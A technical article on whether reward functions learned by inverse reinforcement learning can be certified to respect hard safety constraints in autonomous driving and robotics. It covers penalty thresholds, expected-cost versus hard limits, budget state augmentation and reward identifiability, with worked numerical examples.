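# Certifying That Learned Reward Functions Respect Hard Safety Constraints in Autonomous Control

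## What is being certified: reward, policy or system

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use examples of skilled behaviour to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The result is a reward function, a formula that gives better situations higher scores. A vehicle or robot can then plan by searching for the actions with the highest total score. Engineers have used IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers and to steer a self-driving car through Las Vegas.

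Such machines also have hard limits. A car must not hit a pedestrian, and a delivery drone must not run out of charge in the air. A certificate for such a limit consists of a safety claim, its assumptions, and evidence that the claim follows from them, which is roughly what certification standards for safety-critical software require. Certifying this is difficult because the limit applies to what the machine does, while IRL produces only a score. How the machine acts on that score depends on a planner, a model of the vehicle and the vehicle itself.

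### States, actions and rewards

Such a control problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a car driving towards a wall across the road, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the wall, and the actions are to accelerate, hold speed or brake. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, a second of braking normally reduces the speed by 6 m/s, but on ice it may reduce it by only 2 m/s. The reward assigns a number to each state, perhaps a small bonus for progress and a large penalty for touching the wall. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state, such as "brake whenever the wall is closer than 50 m".

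Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value of a policy π is the average discounted total over all the runs that chance might produce:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, R is the reward and E is the average. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value. Given the transition probabilities and the reward, standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy, at least for problems of moderate size.

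### Why engineers learn rewards

Supplying the reward is the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the factors a highway driver trades off: following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. A hand-written reward needs an exact weight for each, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence.

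Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined hand-written rewards from research on self-driving cars. Of the nine rewards for which they could make the comparison, seven gave a higher total score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even the strictest of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

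*TreeIRL* (2025), which describes a planner for urban driving, presents IRL as a promising answer to the reward-design problem, on the assumption that an implicit reward guides human driving. Learning a reward can also generalise better than copying the driver's actions directly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it has learned that the expert favours fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route from an intersection the expert never visited, where having memorised the expert's turns would not help.

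Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. Rewards are learned because the true one is unknown, so this is a serious obstacle to certification. They call blind trust in a learned reward particularly unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

### Two classic forms of IRL

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

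R(s) = w · φ(s)

The vector φ(s) holds the features, each between 0 and 1, such as "has just collided" or "is in the right lane". The vector w holds the unknown weights. Substituting this into the formula for value gives V(π) = w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

These are the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that it accumulates. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, these totals are all one needs to know about the policy to compute its value.

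The method first estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and picks an arbitrary starting policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for the new weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. When it stops, some policy in the collection, or a random mixture of them, comes within ε of the expert's value. This holds whatever the expert's true weights were, as long as their size is bounded, because two policies with nearly equal feature expectations have nearly equal value under every such reward. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the method may never recover the expert's actual reward.

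They tried it in a highway simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. These included a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly reproduced every style. For the nice driver, the expert's average on the collision feature was 0.0000 and the learned policy's was 0.0001. The averages match very closely, but the learned policy would still violate a ban on collisions.

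The second classic form deals with a gap in the first, which is that many different rewards, and many different mixtures of policies, fit the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature counts, and take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

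P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ is the sum of the features along the path, θ is the vector of reward weights and Z(θ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the weights is a loop. The algorithm computes how often a driver with the current weights would visit each state, subtracts the resulting feature counts from the demonstrated ones, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference until the two agree. With random outcomes the formula gains a factor for the transition probabilities and becomes an approximation, which relies on randomness having little effect on behaviour.

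Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is good evidence about route preferences but not about collisions, since the model's 22 features describe road types, speeds, lanes and turns.

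### Averages, probabilities and hard limits

In a reward, safety is one goal among several. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, lists it with speed, comfort and social norms among the things that drivers trade off. A hard constraint can't be traded off. It must hold at every moment of every run, so a car must never touch the wall, however much time that would save.

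Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses something weaker. An expected-cost constraint limits an average:

E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ

Here c is the cost of taking action a_t in state s_t, and ξ is the budget. An MDP with one or more such constraints in addition to the reward is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. A policy can satisfy a constraint on average cost and still exceed the budget on some trips. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the available charge until it reaches a charging station. Suppose the battery holds 40 kWh, and nine trips in ten need 35 kWh while the tenth needs 60. The average is 37.5 kWh, so the policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint (without discounting), but the car runs out of charge on one trip in ten.

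A third option is to bound the probability that a run ever violates the limit. This is closer to what people usually mean by safety, though any bound above zero still accepts some violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a useful link between the two kinds of bound:

P(run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E[ number of steps spent in unsafe states ]

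If the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.001, at most one run in a thousand contains a violation. This bound requires an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a discounted budget of 0.001 would let about 15% of runs end in a collision at that step. Someone reading a safety claim stated as an expected cost therefore needs to check the discount factor as well as the budget.

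A limit on average cost becomes a hard limit when the budget is exactly zero. If costs are never negative and their average is zero, every run with a nonzero probability has zero cost. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) defines hard constraints this way. Its algorithm uses a very small positive budget, however, because the learned cost is never exactly zero and a zero budget would rule out every policy.

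Which of these a certificate should use depends on the limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) regards constraints on every state as essential for driving and robot manipulation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating safety as a single concept a common mistake. It matches CMDP methods to cost budgets, and barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields to the requirement of never leaving a safe set. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under this stricter requirement usually earn less reward.

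### When the crash is already certain

A hard constraint on contact with the wall restricts the car long before contact. A car moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or 33.3 m. If the wall is 30 m away, the car has not yet violated the constraint, but it will hit the wall at 6.3 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

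The states from which no available action can prevent a violation form the unavoidable-failure set, which control engineers also call the backward reachable tube of the failure states. A policy must stay out of this set to satisfy a hard constraint. Standard learning methods are poorly suited to this because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, they typically assume that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. A car 30 m from the wall cannot get back to safety.

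The shape of the set depends on the physics. At 10 m/s the critical distance is 8.3 m. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the distance at 20 m/s doubles to 66.7 m. An open lane beside the wall would shrink the set, because the car could steer around the wall. Chance also creates intermediate states. If the road may be icy, a car 40 m from the wall might stop, but no policy can guarantee it, and a certificate for a hard constraint has to exclude those states too.

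### Three things a certificate can cover

A correct reward function does not guarantee safe driving, because the car's behaviour also depends on its planner. Suppose an IRL method has perfectly recovered a demonstrator's reward, which gives one point per metre of progress and minus a million for touching the wall. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s uses this reward with a planner that looks one second ahead. Until the wall is 20 m away, none of the plans it considers reach the wall, so the best-scoring plan is to continue at top speed. By the time the penalty affects the scores, the car is 13 m past the last point at which it could have stopped, and it hits the wall at 12.6 m/s even under full braking. With a planner that looks four seconds ahead, the same car would stop in time, since a full stop takes 3.3 seconds.

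A safety claim about a reward must therefore specify the planner that will maximise it, the vehicle's dynamics and the environments in which the vehicle will operate. The claim is that every policy the planner might return satisfies the constraint in all of those environments. This is hard to establish, and harder still with IRL, because part of its appeal is that a learned reward might be reused on new vehicles and new roads. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and new safety constraints only if the method has identified the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations generally leave much more of the reward undetermined.

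A claim about a policy is narrower. Zhou and Li (2017) explain in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* that fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with no choices left in it. Software can then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state without using the reward. This check is useful because, as Zhou and Li warn, a learner can end up with an unsafe policy even when every demonstration was safe. But the result stops applying as soon as anyone retrains the policy or changes the dynamics. It also does little to identify the cause of a fault. In Abbeel and Ng's nice driver, the learned weight on collisions was correctly negative, and the solver worked on a simplified, discretised version of the problem. The stray 0.0001 could be due to weights that were too mild or a solver that was too coarse.

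The deployed system includes more than the policy. The policy in an MDP acts on the true state, whereas a real car acts on an estimate from its sensors, and its software takes time to run. In the MDP, a policy that brakes fully at 35 m from the wall stops with 1.7 m to spare. If the sensor overstates the distance by 2 m, the car hits the wall. Delays can also use up the margin. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second, and at that rate a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between plans.

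The system may also contain parts that make it safer than its policy. A safety filter is a separate check that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. A good one can keep a car from hitting a wall even if the learned reward gives no weight to collisions. A clean driving record is then evidence about the car with its filter, but provides very little evidence about how a car using the same reward would behave without one.

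## Can a reward function encode a hard constraint?

The obvious way to encode a hard constraint in a reward function is to penalize violations heavily. If the designer knows the reward exactly and the planner finds an optimal policy, a large enough penalty can enforce a ban on forbidden states, such as contact with a wall. Even under these conditions, no penalty reliably enforces a limit on average cost in some problems. A reward can enforce a limit on a resource such as battery charge, but in general only if the state includes the remaining charge.

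### One penalty on two maps

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. A shortcut through a hazard reaches the goal in two steps, and the robot pays a penalty p on the first of them. The shortcut is worth

0.9² × 10 − 0.9p = 8.1 − 0.9p

A safe route takes three steps and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The robot therefore takes the safe route whenever p is above 0.9. With p = 1, the shortcut is worth 7.2, so the robot avoids the hazard, but the margin is only 0.09.

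On a second map, the safe route takes four steps and is worth 6.561. With p = 1 the shortcut is still worth 7.2, so a robot maximizing the same reward now goes through the hazard. To prevent this, p must exceed 1.71. A safety certificate for this reward that was valid on the first map would not hold on the second.

A larger penalty would have covered both maps. The detour's value stays above zero however long it is, and p = 9 reduces the shortcut's value to zero, so any penalty of 9 or more is safe on every map of this kind. Such a bound exists because the robot can gain only a limited amount by going through the hazard.

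### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Safe Value Functions*. They consider a deterministic system in which a run ends when it reaches a failure state, and the designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward on failure. For any p above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure forever from every state where this is still possible. These policies also earn as much task reward as any safe policy can, so in theory a penalty far above the threshold does no harm.

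The theorem also requires a maximum number of steps T within which any run that enters the unavoidable-failure set fails. In the proof, a robot that enters the set may collect task reward for a while, but within T steps it incurs the penalty, which discounting shrinks to no less than γ^T p. Raising p therefore lowers the value of every state in the set without limit. It does not affect the value of a safe policy, which never incurs the penalty. When p is large enough, every state in the set has a value so far below that of the worst safe state that no optimal policy enters the set.

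For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_U is the highest task reward for one step from a state in the unavoidable-failure set. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends in that set, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays out of it. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst safe starting state. A smaller penalty may also work, since the formula uses the worst case for every term.

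Because the formula divides by γ^T, the sufficient penalty depends on both the discount factor and the system's dynamics. A car at 20 m/s that is just too close to a wall to stop can brake for about 3.3 seconds before it hits. If it makes ten decisions a second, T is about 33. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 33 steps away is discounted to 3% of its original size. If every task reward lies between 0 and 1, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 350. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 42 is sufficient because most of it remains after discounting.

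A longer planning horizon can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses reward for every moment it stays on the shelf, gains reward while it falls, and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. It can also drive to the far end of the shelf, where the losses stop. Suppose the fall takes one second and crossing the whole shelf takes five. The threshold is about 59 with a planning horizon of 0.2 seconds and 4.4 with a horizon of one second, but it rises to 5.4 with a horizon of ten seconds. The longest horizon gives more weight to the losses on the way to the far end, which makes jumping off more attractive.

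The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. The same paper simulates a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for being at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite also earns 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty must be at least 111, because the satellite can collect this reward when it is already doomed. A reward that instead subtracts points for high speed and thruster use requires a penalty of at least 136, because it makes some safe states look worse than doomed ones.

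An engineer can add a penalty of this kind to a reward learned by IRL if the learned reward has known bounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of features between 0 and 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, no state's reward can exceed the sum of the positive weights. A neural-network reward may have no useful upper limit unless the designer clips its output. The engineer also needs to know T, which depends on the vehicle's dynamics. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain.

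The theorem assumes that failure ends the run, but in the two-map example the robot survives the hazard and goes on to collect the goal reward. The result still holds if runs can continue after failure, with a higher threshold to offset whatever the robot can earn afterwards.

Chance is a more serious complication. Suppose the shortcut triggers the penalty only one time in a hundred and leads to the goal either way. The shortcut is then worth 8.1 − 0.009p, and the thresholds on the two maps rise from 0.9 and 1.71 to 90 and 171. An MDP with finitely many states and actions still has a finite threshold if some policy is perfectly safe, but the rarer the accident, the larger the penalty must be. If every route carries some risk, no policy satisfies the hard constraint, and the penalty only determines how risk is weighed against reward.

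### Large penalties in practice

These results describe policies that always choose the best action. Maximum-entropy IRL instead models behaviour as random, with better paths more likely. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train such policies, which give every action some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy exactly safe. However, a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each dangerous action below any chosen level δ and makes the policy's most likely action safe.

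On the first map, a robot that chooses between the two routes in this way takes the hazardous one 48% of the time with p = 1 and about once in 3,600 choices with p = 10. But δ applies to a single decision. A policy that makes a fatal choice with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps fails on 63% of runs. The risk over a run therefore depends on whether the deployed planner samples from its policy or always takes the most likely action.

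In the 2021 paper, Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values or the controller. The proof relies on the values of doomed states falling while those of safe states stay the same, but in a network, changing one often changes the other. Very large penalties can also cause numerical errors. If a penalty of a million dominates the values, a network that is accurate to 0.01% can be wrong by 100, which is ten times the reward for reaching the goal in the two-map example.

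Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested low and high penalties on two simulated tasks in which following the target path would break the constraint. In one, a wheeled robot had to stay within 1.8 m of a lane's centre, but its target path swung 2.5 m to either side. In the other, a quadrotor's target path was a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. They also tested two standard methods for expected-cost constraints: a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each policy update. Their method adds a projection layer, which replaces each action with the nearest one that keeps a recovery manoeuvre available. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 tests after each training run.

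| Method | Safe runs, lane | Sideways error | Safe runs, loop | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Projection layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty produced far more safe runs than either of the methods designed for constraints. On the lane task, though, the robot strayed about twice as far from its path as it did with the projection layer. On the loop, about ten of the 10,000 runs still went above the ceiling, by at most 4 mm. With the projection layer, every run was safe, but the trained policy did not achieve this on its own. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training on the quadrotor task, none of the runs were safe.

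Two other papers from 2026 also report that penalties can fail to enforce a constraint. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares two uses of the same one-step-ahead safety check. As an override that replaces unsafe actions, the check allowed no violations, by construction. As an adjustable penalty, it left a violation rate of up to 35% on a simulated quadrotor even with the best policy saved during training, and 59% with the final policy. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which concerns expected-cost constraints, reports that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large penalties. Without careful tuning, the policy either becomes too cautious or keeps violating the constraint.

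*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a penalty, whether hand-picked or learned, does not guarantee that the optimal policy will never violate the constraint. It proves the weaker result that, if the penalty is large enough and a safe policy exists, other actions close to those of the optimal policy satisfy the constraint and still make progress on the task. This is a reason to let the learned values guide a planner that enforces the constraint explicitly.

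### Limits on average cost

An expected-cost constraint permits some violations, which makes it much harder to express as a reward. Suppose a robot chooses once between a risky route with a cost of 1 and a safe route with a cost of 0, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.5. The risky route is faster, so the best permitted policy takes it with probability 0.5.

Given this behaviour, an IRL method looks for a reward that makes the 50/50 mixture optimal. The value of the mixture is the average of the rewards for the two routes. If one route had a higher reward, always taking it would beat the mixture, so the two rewards must be equal. Any reward that makes the mixture optimal therefore also makes it optimal to always take the risky route, which has twice the permitted cost.

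In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that for some constrained MDPs, every reward that IRL could return has at least one optimal policy that violates the constraints (Proposition 1). This is because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs only randomised policies satisfy the constraints.

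Their example is slightly stricter than the one above, because it puts a budget of 0.5 on each of the two actions. The robot's safe route might make it late, for example, and its operator might accept lateness at most half the time. Always taking the safe route then also breaks a constraint, and only the 50/50 mixture satisfies both.

Tuning a penalty by hand does not solve the problem. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a risk budget allows an action that leads to failure 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes this action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, so a solver could return the permitted policy or one that always fails.

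Proposition 1 concerns what a reward can guarantee, so a particular policy derived from that reward may still be safe. For example, the mixture of policies that Abbeel and Ng's method can return has an average cost close to the expert's if the cost is a weighted sum of the reward's features. If two routes have equal rewards, a maximum-entropy policy takes each half the time, as the constraint requires. In both cases one could certify the policy but not the reward, because another planner could maximise the same reward and always take the risk.

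Learning from several tasks at once may not help, because there may be no single penalty that represents the constraint in all of them. Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues shows that this can happen even if the task rewards are known. For example, the robot that may only use the 50/50 mixture could have two tasks. In the first, both routes earn 1. In the second, the risky route earns 0 and the safe route earns 1.

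The mixture is optimal in the first task only if the shared penalty is the same for both routes. It is optimal in the second only if the penalty is exactly 1 smaller for the risky route, which cancels out the difference in reward. No single penalty can meet both conditions, so Lindner and colleagues infer the constraints separately from the reward.

Neither proposition contradicts the theorem about forbidden states, because both examples need a budget above zero. When the budget is zero, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the safe states, as Massiani and colleagues point out, and it has an optimal policy that never randomises. Any finite set of tasks that meet the theorem's conditions then has a shared penalty, which only has to exceed the largest of their thresholds. For the two maps, p = 2 works. The remaining difficulty is learning the penalty from data, since a demonstrator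 who takes the three-step route on the first map would do so whether p was 1, 2 or 1,000.

### Batteries and other budgets

A limit on battery use applies to the total used so far, which can't be determined from the car's position alone. The electric car in the earlier example has a 40 kWh battery and needs 35 kWh on nine trips in ten and 60 kWh on the tenth. If every trip uses half its energy by the midpoint, and there is a charging station there, the car reaches the station on an ordinary trip with 22.5 kWh left and needs another 17.5 kWh. On a bad trip, it arrives with 10 kWh left and needs another 30 kWh.

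If the state contains only the car's position, the policy cannot distinguish these two arrivals. The car can either stop to charge on every trip, which wastes time on nine trips in ten, or drive past and sometimes run out of charge.

When a limit must hold on every run, a policy that ignores how much it has already used may be suboptimal or may break the limit, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. Sometimes even excessive caution does not help. Suppose a delivery drone is waiting outside a gate that opens at random moments. If it always waits, it may drain its battery, and if it always flies back to charge, it never delivers anything. If it chooses at random between the two, it may still wait too long. The only policies that never run out of charge and also eventually deliver are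 those that wait while the charge is sufficient and then fly back to charge.

If the reward ignores battery charge, a planner that tracks the charge in its model still treats a flat battery only as the loss of later rewards. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the discount is 0.9 per step, and a direct three-step route has a 5% chance of draining the battery on the way. That route is worth 0.95 × 7.29 = 6.93. A four-step route past a charger has no such risk but is worth only 6.561, so the planner chooses the direct route.

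The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state and penalise running out. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed this idea for reinforcement learning. Without discounting, the remaining budget z starts at the full budget d, and each step subtracts the cost l of the action:

z_0 = d,  z_{t+1} = z_t − l(s_t, a_t)

Costs are never negative, so once the total exceeds the budget, it stays above it. "The total cost is at most d" therefore means the same as "z never falls below zero". This turns a limit on the whole run into a forbidden set of states, those with z below zero. In the car example, arriving at the station with 22.5 kWh and arriving with 10 kWh are now different states. Driving past the station with 10 kWh enters the unavoidable-failure set.

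*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) restates the method as keeping the reward the same while z is at least zero and setting it to minus infinity when z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are certain, this gives the same optimal policies as the original constraint. Their algorithm has to use a finite penalty, and they prove that as this penalty grows, the resulting values approach those under an infinite penalty. Since an overspent budget is now a forbidden state, the finite threshold from *Safe Value Functions* also applies if the new problem meets that theorem's conditions.

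If outcomes are random, a finite penalty can still limit the chance of running out. Jiang and colleagues give a sufficient size. In their scheme, a run that breaks the budget loses λ times its total cost. The probability of breaking the budget is at most α if

λ ≥ (Ψ − Ψ_safe) / (α c_max)

Here Ψ is the best average reward without any budget, and Ψ_safe is the best when no run may exceed the budget c_max. Suppose ignoring the budget would raise the car's average reward from 8 to 10. With a budget of 40 kWh, λ must be 50 to keep the risk of exceeding it below one in a thousand, and 50,000 to keep that risk below one in a million. Only an infinite penalty guarantees, in every such problem, that no run exceeds the budget.

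A running total in the state makes the limit hard only if the penalty is also strong enough. Yu and colleagues keep their penalty for each step bounded because they want a good long-run average. They prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, but in that total, unspent allowance offsets overspending. This works for an average, but not for a drone that crashes when it uses too much energy, because saving energy later can't undo the crash.

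Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how much the type of limit matters. On a simulated driving task, they trained one version of their agent to keep its average cost within a budget and another to avoid exceeding the budget on individual runs. Both versions' state included the cost accumulated so far. The first kept its average cost just below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded the budget, sometimes reaching more than twice the limit. The second's average excess over the budget was almost zero, and it earned slightly less reward. The budget is an input to the trained policy, so an operator can change it without retraining.

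In the equation for z, the budget can only shrink. Consumption MDPs, a model from formal verification, also include places where the vehicle can recharge to full capacity. In a small example from *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021), a vehicle needs a capacity of at least 11 units to guarantee that it reaches its target. In one state, it should take a certain action only if it has at least 10 units left.

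*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that computes a strategy for visiting targets repeatedly without ever running out of a resource. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. The strategies in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) send the agent to a charging point when the resource level becomes too low to continue safely. These guarantees assume that each action uses a known amount of the resource, which would have to be a worst-case figure for a drone in changing wind.

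With IRL, the designer must include the remaining charge among the reward's features before learning starts, and the demonstration logs must record it. Ziebart and colleagues' features omit it, so a reward learned from them could not favor stopping when the battery is nearly empty and driving on when it is nearly full, however much taxi data was used.

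## What demonstrations leave undetermined and what they presuppose

Demonstrations show which actions a person took, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. IRL fills this gap with assumptions:

- The demonstrator is close to optimal, and departs from optimality in a known way.
- The demonstrations are safe.
- The reward's features can describe the hazard.
- The method uses the right transition probabilities and discount factor.
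- The vehicle will operate in conditions like those of the demonstrations.

Even if all five hold, many rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, which is called partial identifiability. This is often harmless on the road where the demonstrations took place, but on a different road one of these rewards can penalize a crash while another does not.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

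How much demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward function depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common models of this choice. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q.
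- A softmax demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). A larger β means fewer mistakes.
- A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises the usual discounted total plus a bonus of α for each unit of entropy, a measure of how random its choices are.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which changes to the reward leave each demonstrator's behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state, because the additions cancel along a run:

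[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = −Φ(s_0)

Every run from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. Adding a constant to every step is a special case. The cancellation assumes that runs go on forever. If a crash ends the run, subtracting 1 from every step takes 10 points from a safe run at γ = 0.9, but only 1 point from a run that crashes on its first step.

Redistribution instead changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. Suppose a car that takes a bend fast gets round nine times in ten and otherwise slides off the road. The average reward is 0 if getting round earns 1 and sliding off earns −9, but it is also 0 if getting round earns −1 and sliding off earns 9.

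For softmax and maximum-entropy demonstrators, the only ambiguity in the reward comes from shaping and redistribution. Neither changes the ranking of policies as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Given unlimited data and the right model of the demonstrator, a learned reward therefore ranks all policies as the true reward does, and it enforces a ban on that road if the true reward does.

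An optimal demonstrator reveals much less about the reward. Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal fits the demonstrations equally well, which is why the penalty in the two-map example could be 1, 2 or 1,000. The demonstrations identify the best policies but, except in trivial problems, not the ranking of the others. If several actions are equally good and the demonstrator shows only some of them, the demonstrations may not even identify all the best policies.

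Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change how often a softmax demonstrator makes mistakes, so the data determine the scale of the reward if β is known.

### A different road or a different discount

Suppose that taking the bend slowly is worth −1 because it wastes time, and that β = 1. A softmax driver then goes fast 73% of the time under either of the two rewards for the bend. On a wet road where a fast car slides off half the time, going fast is worth −4 under the first reward and +4 under the second, so a planner would slow down only if it used the first.

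Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid that has a slippery floor. Two rewards that both favour moving right become exact opposites when the floor stops slipping. They prove that this can happen with any change in the transition probabilities, however small. The distance between two rewards runs from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. For any given behaviour, some pairs of rewards that fit it are at distance 1 under the new dynamics.

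The ambiguity is even greater for outcomes that have probability zero under the original dynamics, because redistribution can give them any reward. On a dry road, a car that starts braking 40 m from a wall at 20 m/s always stops in time. If the reward can depend on each transition separately, demonstrations on that road don't constrain the reward for braking at 40 m and still hitting the wall, which could happen on ice.

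Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble through shaping. On a route with an intermediate stop, raising the reward for reaching the stop by γX and lowering the reward for leaving it by X keeps the route's value the same under discount factor γ. But if the demonstrator's γ was 0.9 and the planner uses 0.89, the route gains 0.01X. With X = 1,000, the gain is 10 points, which is enough to make the planner take a route that the demonstrator would have avoided.

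These are worst cases, and an algorithm won't necessarily return such an odd reward. But a safety claim about every reward consistent with the data has to cover them. A narrower claim needs evidence about which rewards the algorithm can return.

### Demonstrators who obey a limit

A demonstrator who obeys a known limit can seem to value the goal less than they do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, where the second action earns 2 more reward than the first. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would take the second action 88% of the time, but a limit allows only 75%. A method that ignores the limit infers a reward difference of 1.10 instead of 2. A method that accounts for the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, since a demonstrator who valued the second action even more would also stop at 75%. In general, each limit that the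 demonstrator only just meets adds to the ambiguity that reward shaping already creates.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze rewards that depend only on the state and action. Shaping then adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the average is over next states under the original transition probabilities. If these probabilities change, the added terms no longer cancel. Their transfer guarantee therefore requires knowing the true reward up to a constant, even for nearby dynamics. Demonstrations never determine the reward that closely if every state-action pair can have its own reward. When the reward also depends on the next state, the added terms cancel along each individual run, and Skalse and Abate show that such shaping is harmless under any dynamics.

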